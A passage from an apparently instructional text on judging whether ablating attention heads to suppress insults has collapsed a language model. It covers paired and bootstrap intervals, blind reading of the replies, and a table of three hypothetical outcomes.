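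The difference is (5 − 14)/300, or −3 points. Its standard error is

√((19/300 − 0.03²) / 300) = 0.0144

which gives a 95% interval from about −5.8 to −0.2 points. If the experimenter ignored the pairing and treated the replies as two separate samples, the interval would run from −6.6 to +0.6 and would include no change at all.

The paired interval shows a small loss that is probably real, and it stays within the limit of 10 points. Checking the limit matters because a small experiment can easily miss a difference. With only 30 prompts, the interval could include both no change and a loss of more than 10 points, so it would not show whether the loss was within the limit.

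A bootstrap gives similar intervals for measures that have no simple formula. The program draws 300 prompts at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which presents a set of tests for steering methods, resamples concepts 5,000 times, keeping all the measures for a concept together and recalculating the composite score each time. The paper notes that intervals like these don't cover the variation from generating or judging the replies again. The second run of the intact model gives a rough idea of that variation.

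#### Reading the replies

Before deciding whether the model has collapsed, someone should read complete replies from the intact and ablated models, mixed together and without labels. A random sample of 20 replies from each model shows its typical text, and the 20 lowest-scoring replies show how it fails. Readers can notice faults that no measure covers, such as an apology at the end of every answer. They can also catch errors in the measures, such as a loop detector set off by a song's refrain.

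#### Three possible results

The last three columns of the table are alternative results for the targeted ablation. The first three rows of each column add up to 100%.

| Measure | Intact | Random sets, average | Specific effect | General damage | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provoked replies: coherent, with insults | 60% | 57% | 8% | 20% | 2% |
| Provoked replies: coherent, no insults | 37% | 38% | 87% | 22% | 3% |
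| Provoked replies: incoherent | 3% | 5% | 5% | 58% | 95% |
| Usable ordinary replies | 96% | 94% | 93% | 41% | 5% |
| Rise in loss on human text, in nats | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Generated-text perplexity | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary replies that end in a loop | 1% | 2% | 2% | 9% | 92% |
| Written arithmetic correct | 80% | 76% | 75% | 30% | 4% |
| Most common new symptom | – | – | None | Drift from the prompt | Repetition |

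The ablation worked without collapsing the model. Insulting replies fell from 60% to 8%, and coherent, polite replies took their place. The share of usable ordinary replies fell by three percentage points, compared with two after removing random heads. The experimenter should still test related behaviours before calling the effect specific to insults.

**General damage.** The share of replies that were coherent insults fell by 40 points, mostly because the ablation broke the text. Among coherent replies, 62% contained insults in the intact model (60 out of 97) and 48% in the ablated one (20 out of 42). If the ablation had broken replies without affecting insults, about 26% of all replies would still be coherent insults (62% of 42%). The observed figure is 20%, so only about 6 of the 40 points suggest an effect on insults, and that estimate assumes the broken replies would otherwise have contained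 insults as often as the rest.

With 41% of its ordinary replies usable, this model fails the test but has not necessarily collapsed. The results for each kind of task would settle whether it has. If the model still answers most factual questions and chats normally but can't write a story or a summary, it has lost only the ability to write longer text. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did little harm, so the number removed is not the cause. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros would show whether zeroing them caused the damage.

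**Loops.** This model has collapsed, because 92% of its ordinary replies end in a loop and only 5% are usable, too few for most kinds of task to reach 20% usable replies. Yet insults have almost disappeared, its perplexity on its own text is better than the intact model's, and its loss on human text has barely risen. An experimenter who measured only these three things would have reported a success.

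The verdict applies only to the decoding settings used in the test. If a repetition penalty made the replies usable again, the experimenter could report that the model works with the penalty and collapses without it, but would have to repeat the tests for insults with the penalty on, because a model that has stopped looping may start insulting people again.
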